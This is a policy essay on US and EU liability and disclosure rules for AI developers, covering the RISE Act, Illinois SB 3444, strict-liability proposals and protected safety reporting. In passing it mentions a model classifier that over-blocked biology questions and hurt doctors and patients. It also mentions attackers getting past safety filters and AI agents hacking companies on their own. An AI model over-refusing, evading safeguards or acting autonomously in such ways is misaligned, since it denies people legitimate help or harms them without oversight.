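An "error" under the bill includes false, misleading or incomplete output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". It also includes a failure to do something the product is presented as able to do. A negligence plaintiff normally has to prove that the harm was foreseeable, so the immunity would cover many cases that a patient could otherwise win.

To qualify, a developer has to provide three documents:

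- **The model card** is a public technical document on the product's training data, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses and limitations. It must also describe the developer's safeguards against errors, though the bill does not specifically require a miss rate.
- **The model specification** contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. These include the hidden system prompt, any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers. The developer may remove only trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety, and has to justify each redaction in writing.
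- **The guide for professionals** must describe known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses, clearly and conspicuously.

The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer that was merely careless would keep it.

Developers also have to update their documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering "a new and material failure mode". Under the text, a developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity only if the missing update causes harm after that date, although VentureBeat reported that missing the deadline was enough. Suppose a developer discovers a serious fault on 1 March and tells nobody. A patient hurt on 20 March probably can't sue successfully unless the silence was reckless. A patient hurt on 20 April can, but has to show that an update would have prevented the injury, for instance because the doctor would have read it and checked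 the dose.

Finally, the bill would override state law, which governs most injury claims. Plaintiffs could still sue for fraud, for knowing misrepresentation, or when the product was used outside professional practice. These exceptions might not help them if a developer carelessly overstated its product's accuracy but believed what it published.

The bill is narrower than the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress was debating at the time. According to PYMNTS, the moratorium would have stopped states from imposing liability or putting legal obstacles in the way of AI systems' design, performance and documentation. Lummis's bill limits relief to professional use and attaches conditions to it.

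Congress has shown little interest in the RISE Act. As of April 2026, the American Institute of Physics's bill tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), listed no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. The bill was meant to take effect on 1 December 2025, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

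### A doctor, a patient and a known error

Suppose a developer sells small medical practices a model that turns scanned notes into medication lists. Its guide for doctors discloses that the model misplaces the decimal point in 1 of every 500 handwritten notes, reading 0.5 as 5, for example. Practices run 200,000 handwritten notes through the model each year, which produces 400 errors. Staff catch 99% of them, but the other four lead to patients receiving the wrong dose. On average, one of those four patients suffers a serious injury, with losses of $3 million. Retraining the model would cost $400,000 and remove nearly all of these errors, but the developer postpones it to work on a new product.

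A tired doctor approves a tenfold overdose, and the patient's kidneys fail. Under current law, the patient can sue both the doctor and the developer, and a jury could hold both responsible. The case against the doctor depends mainly on whether a competent doctor in the same speciality would have checked the dose. The case against the developer is also good, because retraining would cost $400,000, far less than the cost of the injuries it would prevent. The warning helps the developer's defence, but it does not settle whether a safer design was feasible.

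Under the RISE Act, the patient would probably lose the claim against the developer. A licensed doctor was serving a client, the harm was foreseeable, and the developer had published its documents and described this error. The developer didn't have to update them, because the error was not new. Unless the patient could prove recklessness, only the doctor would have to pay. If the doctor had $1 million of insurance and few other assets, the patient might never collect the remaining $2 million.

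The doctor would also be worse off. The immunity covers the error no matter who brings the claim, so the doctor apparently could not make the developer contribute to the damages. The developer would have saved $400,000 by leaving the fault in place, and the doctor would have paid the resulting damages.

The patient is worst off if the doctor was careful. Suppose the handwriting was ambiguous and the higher dose would have been normal for many patients. A jury might then find that the doctor acted reasonably, and the patient would recover nothing from anyone. Lummis says professionals remain "ultimately responsible" for their decisions, but that is little help to a patient whose doctor did nothing wrong.

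### What the bill does not require

The RISE Act does not require a developer to fix anything, so the company in this example could leave its decimal error in place for years and stay immune by keeping the warning current. However, the immunity does not cover recklessness. A patient could argue that it was reckless to refuse a $400,000 repair when the error rate was published and the injuries amounted to $3 million a year. The developer would reply that it warned every doctor and so did not disregard the risk. Since the bill does not define recklessness, courts would have to choose between these arguments, which would bring back some of the legal uncertainty that Lummis wants to remove.

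The standard for the model card is also relative. Developers have to describe their product "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers", so a vague card would be enough if all of them published vague cards. The standard could rise if a company began publishing detailed miss rates, because its competitors might have to do the same or lose their immunity. But the bill does not define "peers", which could mean the best developers, the average or any comparable company. Courts in negligence cases have been less willing to let an industry set its own standard, as in the 1932 tugboat case. Requiring a minimum list of test results would make the standard harder to weaken.

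A more serious weakness is that the deadline for reporting a new failure mode begins only when the developer "discovers" one, so a company that does not look has nothing to report. Under existing law, a manufacturer that fails to test its product can be liable for what testing would have revealed. The immunity would remove much of the pressure to test, since failing to look is usually negligent rather than reckless, although cancelling a study to avoid its results might still be reckless.

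The model card does not fill this gap, because the comparison with industry peers covers how rigorously a developer describes its evaluations, not how rigorously it carries them out. A developer that ran three easy tests could describe all three in full detail. Congress could fix much of this by starting the 30-day period when the developer discovers a fault or reasonably should have discovered it.

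Even some of the bill's supporters have reservations. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, said his team had advised Lummis's office on the draft and "tentatively" endorsed it. VentureBeat reports that he worried about over-redaction and thought 30 days could be too long in a crisis. He also objected that a company could keep its model specification secret by accepting ordinary liability. That problem is hard to avoid in a voluntary bargain, because tougher conditions give secretive companies more reason to decline.

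### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

A bill in Illinois would have protected developers from liability for much larger disasters. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on 4 February 2026. It covered "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

Developers of these models would not be liable for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways:

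- Someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acted without meaningful human intervention, and its conduct would have been a crime if a person had done the same.

These thresholds would have had strange results. If someone got past the leaky biology filter, made a weapon and seriously injured 60 people, the victims could sue the developer for negligence, but if the weapon injured 140 people, none of them could. Insurance is one possible justification, because few companies could pay for a catastrophe. But the Price-Anderson Act at least leaves the victims of a nuclear accident a pool of insurance money, while SB 3444 provided no compensation for victims of an AI catastrophe.

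In return, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. The protocol would summarise the developer's testing procedures, risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity, use of outside assessors and plans for monitoring the model. The report would summarise the test results and the steps taken to address any risks. Neither document had to include a miss rate. Developers could redact trade secrets and proprietary information without giving a reason, whereas the RISE Act requires a written justification for each redaction.

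The developer also had to follow its own protocol, but only "prior to the release" of the model. If it promised to monitor for misuse and stopped a week after release, it would apparently keep its protection unless its conduct was reckless. It had no duty to report weaknesses discovered later. It could also skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

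A developer that already had a similar protocol could qualify for protection in two other ways. It could agree to follow the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. Or it could agree to let a US federal agency test its models and release information about models already available to the public. The agency's tests might have produced better evidence than a company's own summary, though the agency did not have to publish anything or find the model safe.

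### OpenAI and Anthropic take sides

OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified against a "patchwork" of inconsistent state requirements and called for a federal framework. A spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

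Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who heads its work with state and local governments, told Fortune that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Weil, the law professor, told Munis that developers would get "near total protection" for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, noted that highly dangerous activities usually carry strict liability. The bill would instead have made victims of the worst accidents prove more than ordinary carelessness.

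In May, OpenAI changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony in which Niedermeyer told the state senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it helped align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement.

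That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 required developers to publish a protocol and a transparency report only as a condition for receiving the shield, so without the shield there was almost nothing left to support. Transformer also reports that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

The bill stalled soon afterwards. The senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, after several deadline extensions, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026). BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, showed no further action as of July. The bill will expire when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires safety disclosures without offering a liability shield. The governor signed SB 315 in July, according to JURIST's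 *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

### The White House framework

The Trump administration has sought to limit developers' liability without requiring disclosure in return. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, is a short list of recommendations to Congress. In a section on protecting children, it advises Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation. Elsewhere, it recommends barring states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law.

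In *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Jenner & Block compares the second recommendation to two existing liability shields. One protects gun manufacturers from many suits over crimes committed with their products. The other, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects online platforms from many claims about what their users post. Neither depends on whether the company has published the limits of its safeguards.

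The scope of the proposed protection is unclear. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, explains that some state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act as it then stood, expand developers' responsibility for what others do with their models. Yet the administration would also let states enforce "laws of general applicability", a phrase that Kraus finds ambiguous. Negligence law is very general, so states might still be able to apply it to developers.

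Someone who gets past the biology filter and injures people is clearly a third party acting unlawfully, but the victims would argue that the developer designed the filter badly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* notes that the framework leaves open when a duty to design a product well becomes liability for someone else's conduct. If Congress settled that question in the developer's favour, the developer would be protected from liability whether it had published the filter's miss rate or hidden it. It would have no new reason to publish, and one existing reason, the chance to show a jury that it had been careful, would matter less.

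The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball (2025), would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and those with many users who may be minors to publish model specifications. It would also block some new state regulation of developers for three years. But it grants no immunity, because Ball thinks the ordinary duty to take reasonable care suits a fast-changing technology better than detailed regulation does.

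### Is publication too low a price?

Lummis responds to this criticism that her bill "doesn't create blanket immunity". Professionals would still owe their clients reasonable care, and reckless developers would still be liable. Publishing under the RISE Act would also expose developers to competitors, who could study their specifications, and, as VentureBeat points out, to attackers, who could use the published prompts and failure modes to plan attacks. A company that admitted to a serious fault might lose customers to one that had fixed it, which would give it some reason to make repairs even if nobody could sue.

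Supporters can also argue that preventing an injury is better than compensating for it. In the hospital example, disclosure lets a pharmacist catch about two-thirds of the dosing errors. Suppose that without a reward, the developer would disclose nothing but would fix half of the errors for fear of lawsuits. Fewer patients would be hurt if the reward persuaded it to disclose all the errors and fix none. But if the developer would otherwise have fixed 80% of them, the reward would lead to more injuries. The reward therefore makes patients safer only if users catch a larger share of errors than the developer would have fixed to avoid liability. Even then, patients who are still injured may go uncompensated.

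This defence is much weaker for SB 3444. A transparency report would not help victims of a biological weapon protect themselves, and no doctor or lawyer would act as an intermediary between them and the model. Niedermeyer's complaint about inconsistent state rules is a reason to make publication requirements uniform, but not a reason to make victims give up their claims.

The RISE Act would be easier to defend if its immunity for each disclosed fault expired after a reasonable time for repair. The medication developer might have six months after disclosing its decimal error, then face ordinary liability if the error remained. Doctors would get the warning at once, and the developer would still have a financial reason to retrain the model. Congress could also require certification by an outside auditor in addition to publication. Either change would make the immunity less attractive to developers,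 and those with the most to hide would be most likely to refuse it.

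## The case for keeping full liability and requiring disclosure

The RISE Act and SB 3444 would both reward developers for publishing safety information by taking away claims that injured people could otherwise bring. Opponents consider that a bad trade because a legislature can require the information, as it does from drug makers, and let victims keep their right to sue.

### Victims who never saw the warning

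Google's AI search summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, as the security expert Bruce Schneier recounts in *AI and Liability* (2026). MacIsaac is suing in Ontario. Tests earlier in 2026 found mistakes in about 10% of Google's AI summaries. A careful reader who knew that might have checked the claim, but MacIsaac could not make strangers check it, so no system card would have protected him.

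In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for errors in its AI summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. Schneier thinks that if lawsuits force Google to make such errors very rare, both its users and the people they search for will benefit.

People injured by an attacker who got past a biology filter are in the same position as MacIsaac, but with worse injuries. They did not choose the model, agree to its terms or get a discount for accepting a weaker filter. Supporters of the RISE Act want liability to fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. They have a point when a doctor can act on the warning, but when the victim is a bystander, the developer should be liable under the same principle.

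Immunity also concentrates the loss on a few people. Suppose the attack injures 50 people, who each lose $2 million, and the developer has 10 million paying customers. If the developer is liable, it can recover the $100 million by charging each customer $10 more. If it is immune, the injured people, who may never have used the model, must each bear the $2 million loss.

Patients are often in much the same position as bystanders, because they are harmed by errors that only their doctors were warned about. In 2025, an analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website warned that a proposal to bar states from regulating AI would block lawsuits over pedestrians killed by self-driving cars and patients misdiagnosed by medical AI, no matter how avoidable the harm was.

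A safer design protects people even if no one reads a warning. The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would keep the duty to design safely separate from the duty to warn under federal law. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a plaintiff could sue because a reasonable alternative design was available, or because the developer failed to give an adequate warning. Courts could also infer a defect from the accident itself if it was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not caused solely by something else. That would help a victim who cannot identify what went wrong inside a model.

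### Requiring what a safe harbour would buy

US drug law already combines compulsory disclosure with liability. A manufacturer has to test a new drug in clinical trials, and the label must list the side effects seen in those trials and how often they occurred. The manufacturer can still face lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug the wrong way. The label mentioned the danger, and the Food and Drug Administration had approved it. The US Supreme Court nevertheless upheld a verdict of more than $6 million, because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning. (The Court later protected makers of generic drugs from most such claims, since they have to copy the original label.)

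In 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a disclosure law with no liability shield, and let SB 3444, which had one, stall. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, which is good evidence that large developers will accept a disclosure law without a reward. But SB 315 requires only summaries, and developers might have fought a law that made them publish their safety tools' miss rates.

The US Constitution puts some limits on compulsory disclosure. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a government can generally require businesses to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A filter's miss rate is closer to a list of ingredients than to an opinion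 about hate speech, although measuring it requires someone to decide which requests count as harmful. A law that specified the test would leave less room to object that the miss rate reflects an opinion.

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government owed a pesticide maker no compensation for disclosing safety data the company had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure.

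### Making the developer pay whatever it knew

If current law were kept, most cases would still depend mainly on what the developer knew. Weil, the law professor who criticised SB 3444, would make that knowledge matter much less. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that negligence law is too narrow. The plaintiff has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, such as another round of retraining, and courts seldom ask whether the developer should have released the model at all. Nobody knows how to make advanced models reliably safe, so a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still put many people at risk.

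Weil proposes strict liability. Courts could adopt it by treating the development of the most dangerous models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, or legislators could enact it.

Strict liability would also change what a developer gains by measuring its safety tools. Suppose a filter has a 50% chance of containing a serious gap, which would cause $10 million of injuries. A study to find out whether the gap exists costs $1 million, and repairing it costs $2 million.

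- **Strict liability.** A developer that does not look can expect to pay $5 million in damages (0.5 × $10 million). If it looks and repairs any gap it finds, it can expect to spend $2 million ($1 million + 0.5 × $2 million). Looking saves it $3 million.
- **Negligence.** Suppose victims can prove in only one case out of five that the developer should have looked. Not looking then costs $1 million on average (0.2 × $5 million), half as much as looking and repairing.

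A strictly liable developer that has measured the gap owes ordinary damages whether or not it publishes the figure, so publishing adds little to those damages. A plaintiff could still use the figure to help prove causation or support punitive damages, and a state could use it in a consumer-protection case. Strict liability would therefore weaken the incentive to hide results but not eliminate it.

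Ordinary damages cannot deter a developer from risking a disaster too large for it to pay for. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal such a risk, even if the developer was not reckless. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a $10 million accident and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, and the developer has $5 billion. The developer has no financial reason to worry about the other $95 billion, which represents an expected harm of $9.5 million (0.0001 × $95 billion). To make the developer account for that harm, a court would have to add $950 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened ($9.5 million ÷ 0.01).

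That award would be 95 times the actual loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Weil's proposal would probably need strong legislation and a sympathetic Supreme Court. Weil also suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to ask for miss rates before setting a price.

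The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that judges are unlikely to adopt strict liability on their own. In the same article, Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to hold companies liable.

A more serious objection is that strict liability could make filters too cautious. A developer would be liable for every harmful request that its filter missed, but almost nobody sues over a harmless question that a model refused to answer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked most biology questions, the refusals hurt doctors, researchers and patients. Under negligence law, a developer can defend a looser filter by pointing to such harm. Strict liability removes that defence, leaving only the fear of losing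 customers to discourage excessive blocking. Legislators could limit the problem by applying strict liability only to the gravest harms, or to harm that an AI agent causes on its own.

### The CLAIM Act and other liability bills

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, focused on AI agents. On 7 October 2026, she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that the draft would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue.

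Under such a rule, a company hacked by an AI agent would not have to prove that the developer built its test environment carelessly. Weil told reporters that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main US hacking law, for example, requires proof of intent. It is less clear that a bill about agents would help people hurt by an attacker who only got instructions from a chatbot.

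Trahan also wants compulsory disclosure. Another of her discussion drafts, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Trahan's office adds in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the Secretary of Commerce could set minimum quality standards. Together, the two drafts cover almost all of the position that developers should disclose more and remain fully liable.

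A New Jersey bill, A5607, would make companies that provide chatbots strictly liable for injuries to users, even if the companies had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Legislators introduced the bill on 5 October 2026, and it was still in committee as of mid-November. It is based on a model bill by three advocacy groups, including the Consumer Federation of America. As Giella describes it, the bill covers injuries to users, so it would help a family like the Raines more than someone like MacIsaac.

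Hawley, a Missouri Republican, prefers a standard that depends more on what the developer knew. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he argued that companies should be responsible if they make an AI product "in a reckless kind of way" and it causes significant harm. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that a bill he was planning would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress at the same hearing to adopt strict liability.

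The choice between these standards matters for disclosure because a plaintiff who has to prove recklessness needs evidence like a published miss rate, while a plaintiff under strict liability can win without it.

### The Senate's proposed duty of care

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader bill in September 2026. It would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises these terms from a Reuters report. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach of the duty. The bill would also override state AI laws. If that included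 state tort law, victims could lose more than they gained from the new duty.

Reuters described the duty as mitigating "known" major risks. If the final text keeps that word, a developer that never measured its biology filter could say it knew of no gap. A separate Senate draft from March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would require developers and the companies that deploy their models to prevent "foreseeable" harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Foreseeable harm includes harm that a careful developer would have anticipated, so ignorance would be a weaker excuse.

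### Bessent, Sacks and the limits of lawsuits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, want to rely on existing liability law instead of new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Their position supports keeping liability but not requiring disclosure. It also fits poorly with the White House's March framework, which would limit developers' liability.

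The main argument for Bessent's view is that a developer knows more about its model than a regulator does. A developer that has to pay for accidents can choose the cheapest way to prevent them, and Congress does not have to guess which tests will matter in two years. Ohm made a related point at the Senate hearing, praising the common law as flexible enough to handle new technology.

But existing law may impose little liability, and a company that expects to win liability cases has little reason to fear them. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the law has not even settled whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do.

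The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains that lawsuits also deter too little when a company cannot pay for all the harm it might do, or when it may escape suit because victims cannot trace their injuries to it. Both problems apply to AI developers, because a biological attack could cost far more than a developer is worth, and victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Shavell concluded that liability and regulation often work best together, because each can cover some of the other's gaps. The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation compares liability rules for AI agents and also calls for research on combining approaches.

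### What developers already have to disclose

Three US states and the European Union now require the largest developers to disclose safety information, and none gives them immunity in return.

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results before releasing a new model, which they can do in a system card.

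The act does not require developers to disclose miss or false-alarm rates. If the developer of the leaky biology filter wrote that it had tested its safeguards against biological misuse and considered the remaining risk acceptable, that might satisfy the act. If it found the gap after release, it would not have to publish a new report unless it also released a new or substantially modified model. The duty to assess risk covers only catastrophes, which the act defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It therefore does not cover OpenAI's failure rates for conversations about suicide.

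California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. During negotiations, legislators added that exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists both changes, along with others that simplified the disclosure duties.

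New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law. It now requires frameworks and summaries but not error rates. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones.

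Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to publish the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This format makes the summaries easier to compare, but it doesn't help verify miss rates that developers haven't included.

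From 2028, large developers in Illinois also have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay may not depend on the result. Auditors will see unredacted documents and report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer has to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. An auditor could catch a company that ignored its own framework. But if the framework never required the company to measure the filter's miss rate, the company could pass the audit without doing so.

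Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A victim can't sue over a missing report, though the laws don't take away ordinary injury claims.

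The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate these models, and must conduct and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that follow its safety chapter give regulators a report on each model that covers its evaluation results, its safeguards and their limitations.

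The code doesn't prescribe a miss rate, but a developer would struggle to describe a filter's limitations honestly without mentioning a known 4% gap. The information goes to the EU's AI Office, however, and the public gets at most a summary. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

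| Law | Miss and false-alarm rates | False statements | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not required; published summaries | Banned, with a good-faith exception | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required; published summaries | Punishable | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not required; machine-readable summaries, plus audits from 2028 | Banned, with a good-faith exception | $1 million, then $3 million |
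| EU AI Act and code of practice | Not prescribed; results and limitations go to the regulator | Misleading answers to the regulator are punishable | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a first fine in Illinois would be at most $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, while the EU could fine it $600 million. A lawsuit by badly injured victims could also cost far more than the state fines, which is a good reason not to treat those fines as a substitute for liability.

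### Missing figures and vague reports

Compulsory disclosure works only if the developer has findings to disclose. The state laws require a company to summarize the assessments it performs under a framework it writes itself. If it never tests how its biology filter handles laboratory troubleshooting, it can comply fully without mentioning the gap.

Formal compliance can even help a company avoid uncomfortable questions. Juraku and Sugawara, cited by Kierans and colleagues, found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. As a result, serious safety problems persisted despite the formal procedures.

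Lawyers can also make a required report too vague to be useful. A statement such as "Our safeguards may not prevent all misuse" is true of every model. US securities regulators have long struggled with vague risk warnings in companies' annual reports. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring a short summary when these warnings exceed 15 pages, and told companies to put generic risks at the end under a separate heading.

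A ban on false statements may encourage companies to be vague. One reader of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, objected that companies would be safest saying nothing about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception reduces that danger, and a company can't leave the required topics out of its report. But it can stop volunteering details in interviews, blog posts and research papers.

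The best argument against this position is that it could discourage voluntary disclosure. OpenAI chose to publish GPT-6 Astra's rates of unsafe answers and needless refusals in its system card, although California law doesn't require either figure. If plaintiffs and state attorneys general keep using such figures in court, OpenAI's lawyers could advise it to publish only the required summary. The public would then know less than it does now, even though disclosure had become compulsory.

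Legislators could prevent part of that retreat by requiring specific figures. A law might require every system card to include the miss rate and false-alarm rate of each major filter, the number and type of test cases, and the date of the test. A vague statement would then violate the law. Both rates are needed because a filter that blocks everything never misses a harmful request. Developers could give the most sensitive details only to a regulator, as they do under the EU's code.

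### A legal duty to test

A developer can't publish a miss rate it has never measured, so a law that requires disclosure must also require testing. Existing law already requires manufacturers to test their products, but courts apply that rule only after someone gets hurt, and the victim has to show what the missing test would have found. A statute could require the test before release and punish a company for skipping it, even if nobody had been injured.

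The EU already requires evaluation and adversarial testing of its riskiest category of models. In the United States, Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models, recommended at the September hearing that Congress require evaluations during development and internal use. Another bill by Hawley, co-sponsored by the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to test advanced AI. Klobuchar has said that any agreement on the Senate's duty-of-care bill must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

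A developer that tests its own model knows the model's weak points but has reason to choose easy cases. A government laboratory has less reason to make the model look good, but it needs skilled staff, access to the model and enough time before release. One compromise would let the developer run the tests on cases that a government agency had chosen and kept secret.

A statute could also help enforce the duty in court. If a developer skipped a required test, the judge could presume that the test would have revealed the gap unless the developer proved otherwise. Skipping the test would then no longer deprive victims of evidence. The EU's new product-liability rules contain a similar presumption against manufacturers that withhold evidence.

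A duty to test still depends on someone knowing what to test for. Regulators might require a developer to test its biology filter on direct requests, foreign languages and known jailbreaks, but not on requests worded as laboratory troubleshooting. No rule would then require the company to investigate the gap the two engineers noticed. Strict liability would give it a financial reason to investigate, since it would pay for any resulting injuries. Under ordinary negligence law, its lawyers could still advise it not to run a study that might produce the best evidence against it.

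## The case for protecting the report but not the conduct

A law can make developers run the tests that regulators have thought of, but it can't easily make them volunteer a problem nobody has asked about, such as a biology filter's failure to catch dangerous requests worded as laboratory troubleshooting. Supporters of a middle position would make that problem safe to report while keeping the developer liable for any harm the filter lets through. Victims of an attack couldn't use the report as evidence, but they could still sue for negligence or defective design using other evidence, and collect full damages.

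The protection can restrict how the report is used, reduce the regulatory penalty, or do both. Aviation and health care already have schemes like this.

### How a protected report would work

Suppose Congress has created such a scheme, and the two engineers tell their manager about the gap on 1 March.

The company first needs to know what it may report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an early blueprint, would include test results, incidents, internal procedures that did not work, and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The engineers' discovery qualifies under that list, although nobody has been hurt. It would not qualify under California's existing duty to report "critical safety incidents", which mostly covers events that have already caused harm.

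The report then goes to a designated body. Kolt and colleagues want this body to be independent, able to keep secrets, and to have the expertise to understand the material and the power to act on it. They suggest that different agencies could handle different subjects, so this report might go to biosecurity specialists. Only the report to that body is protected, so if the company describes the same gap in its system card, plaintiffs can quote the card.

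Deadlines are harder to set. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, and New York will allow 72 hours. A company can report a suspected gap within three days, but measuring it may take weeks. A sensible scheme would set an early deadline for a brief notice and a later one for the analysis. To avoid the RISE Act's loophole, the reporting period should begin when the company finds the problem or should have found it, whichever comes first.

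Congress could model the protection on the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which covers companies that suffer cyberattacks. Nobody may obtain a company's report in discovery or use it as evidence. The same applies to drafts and messages that the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. Regulators generally may not bring an enforcement action based on information they learned solely from the report, but the company remains liable for poor security.

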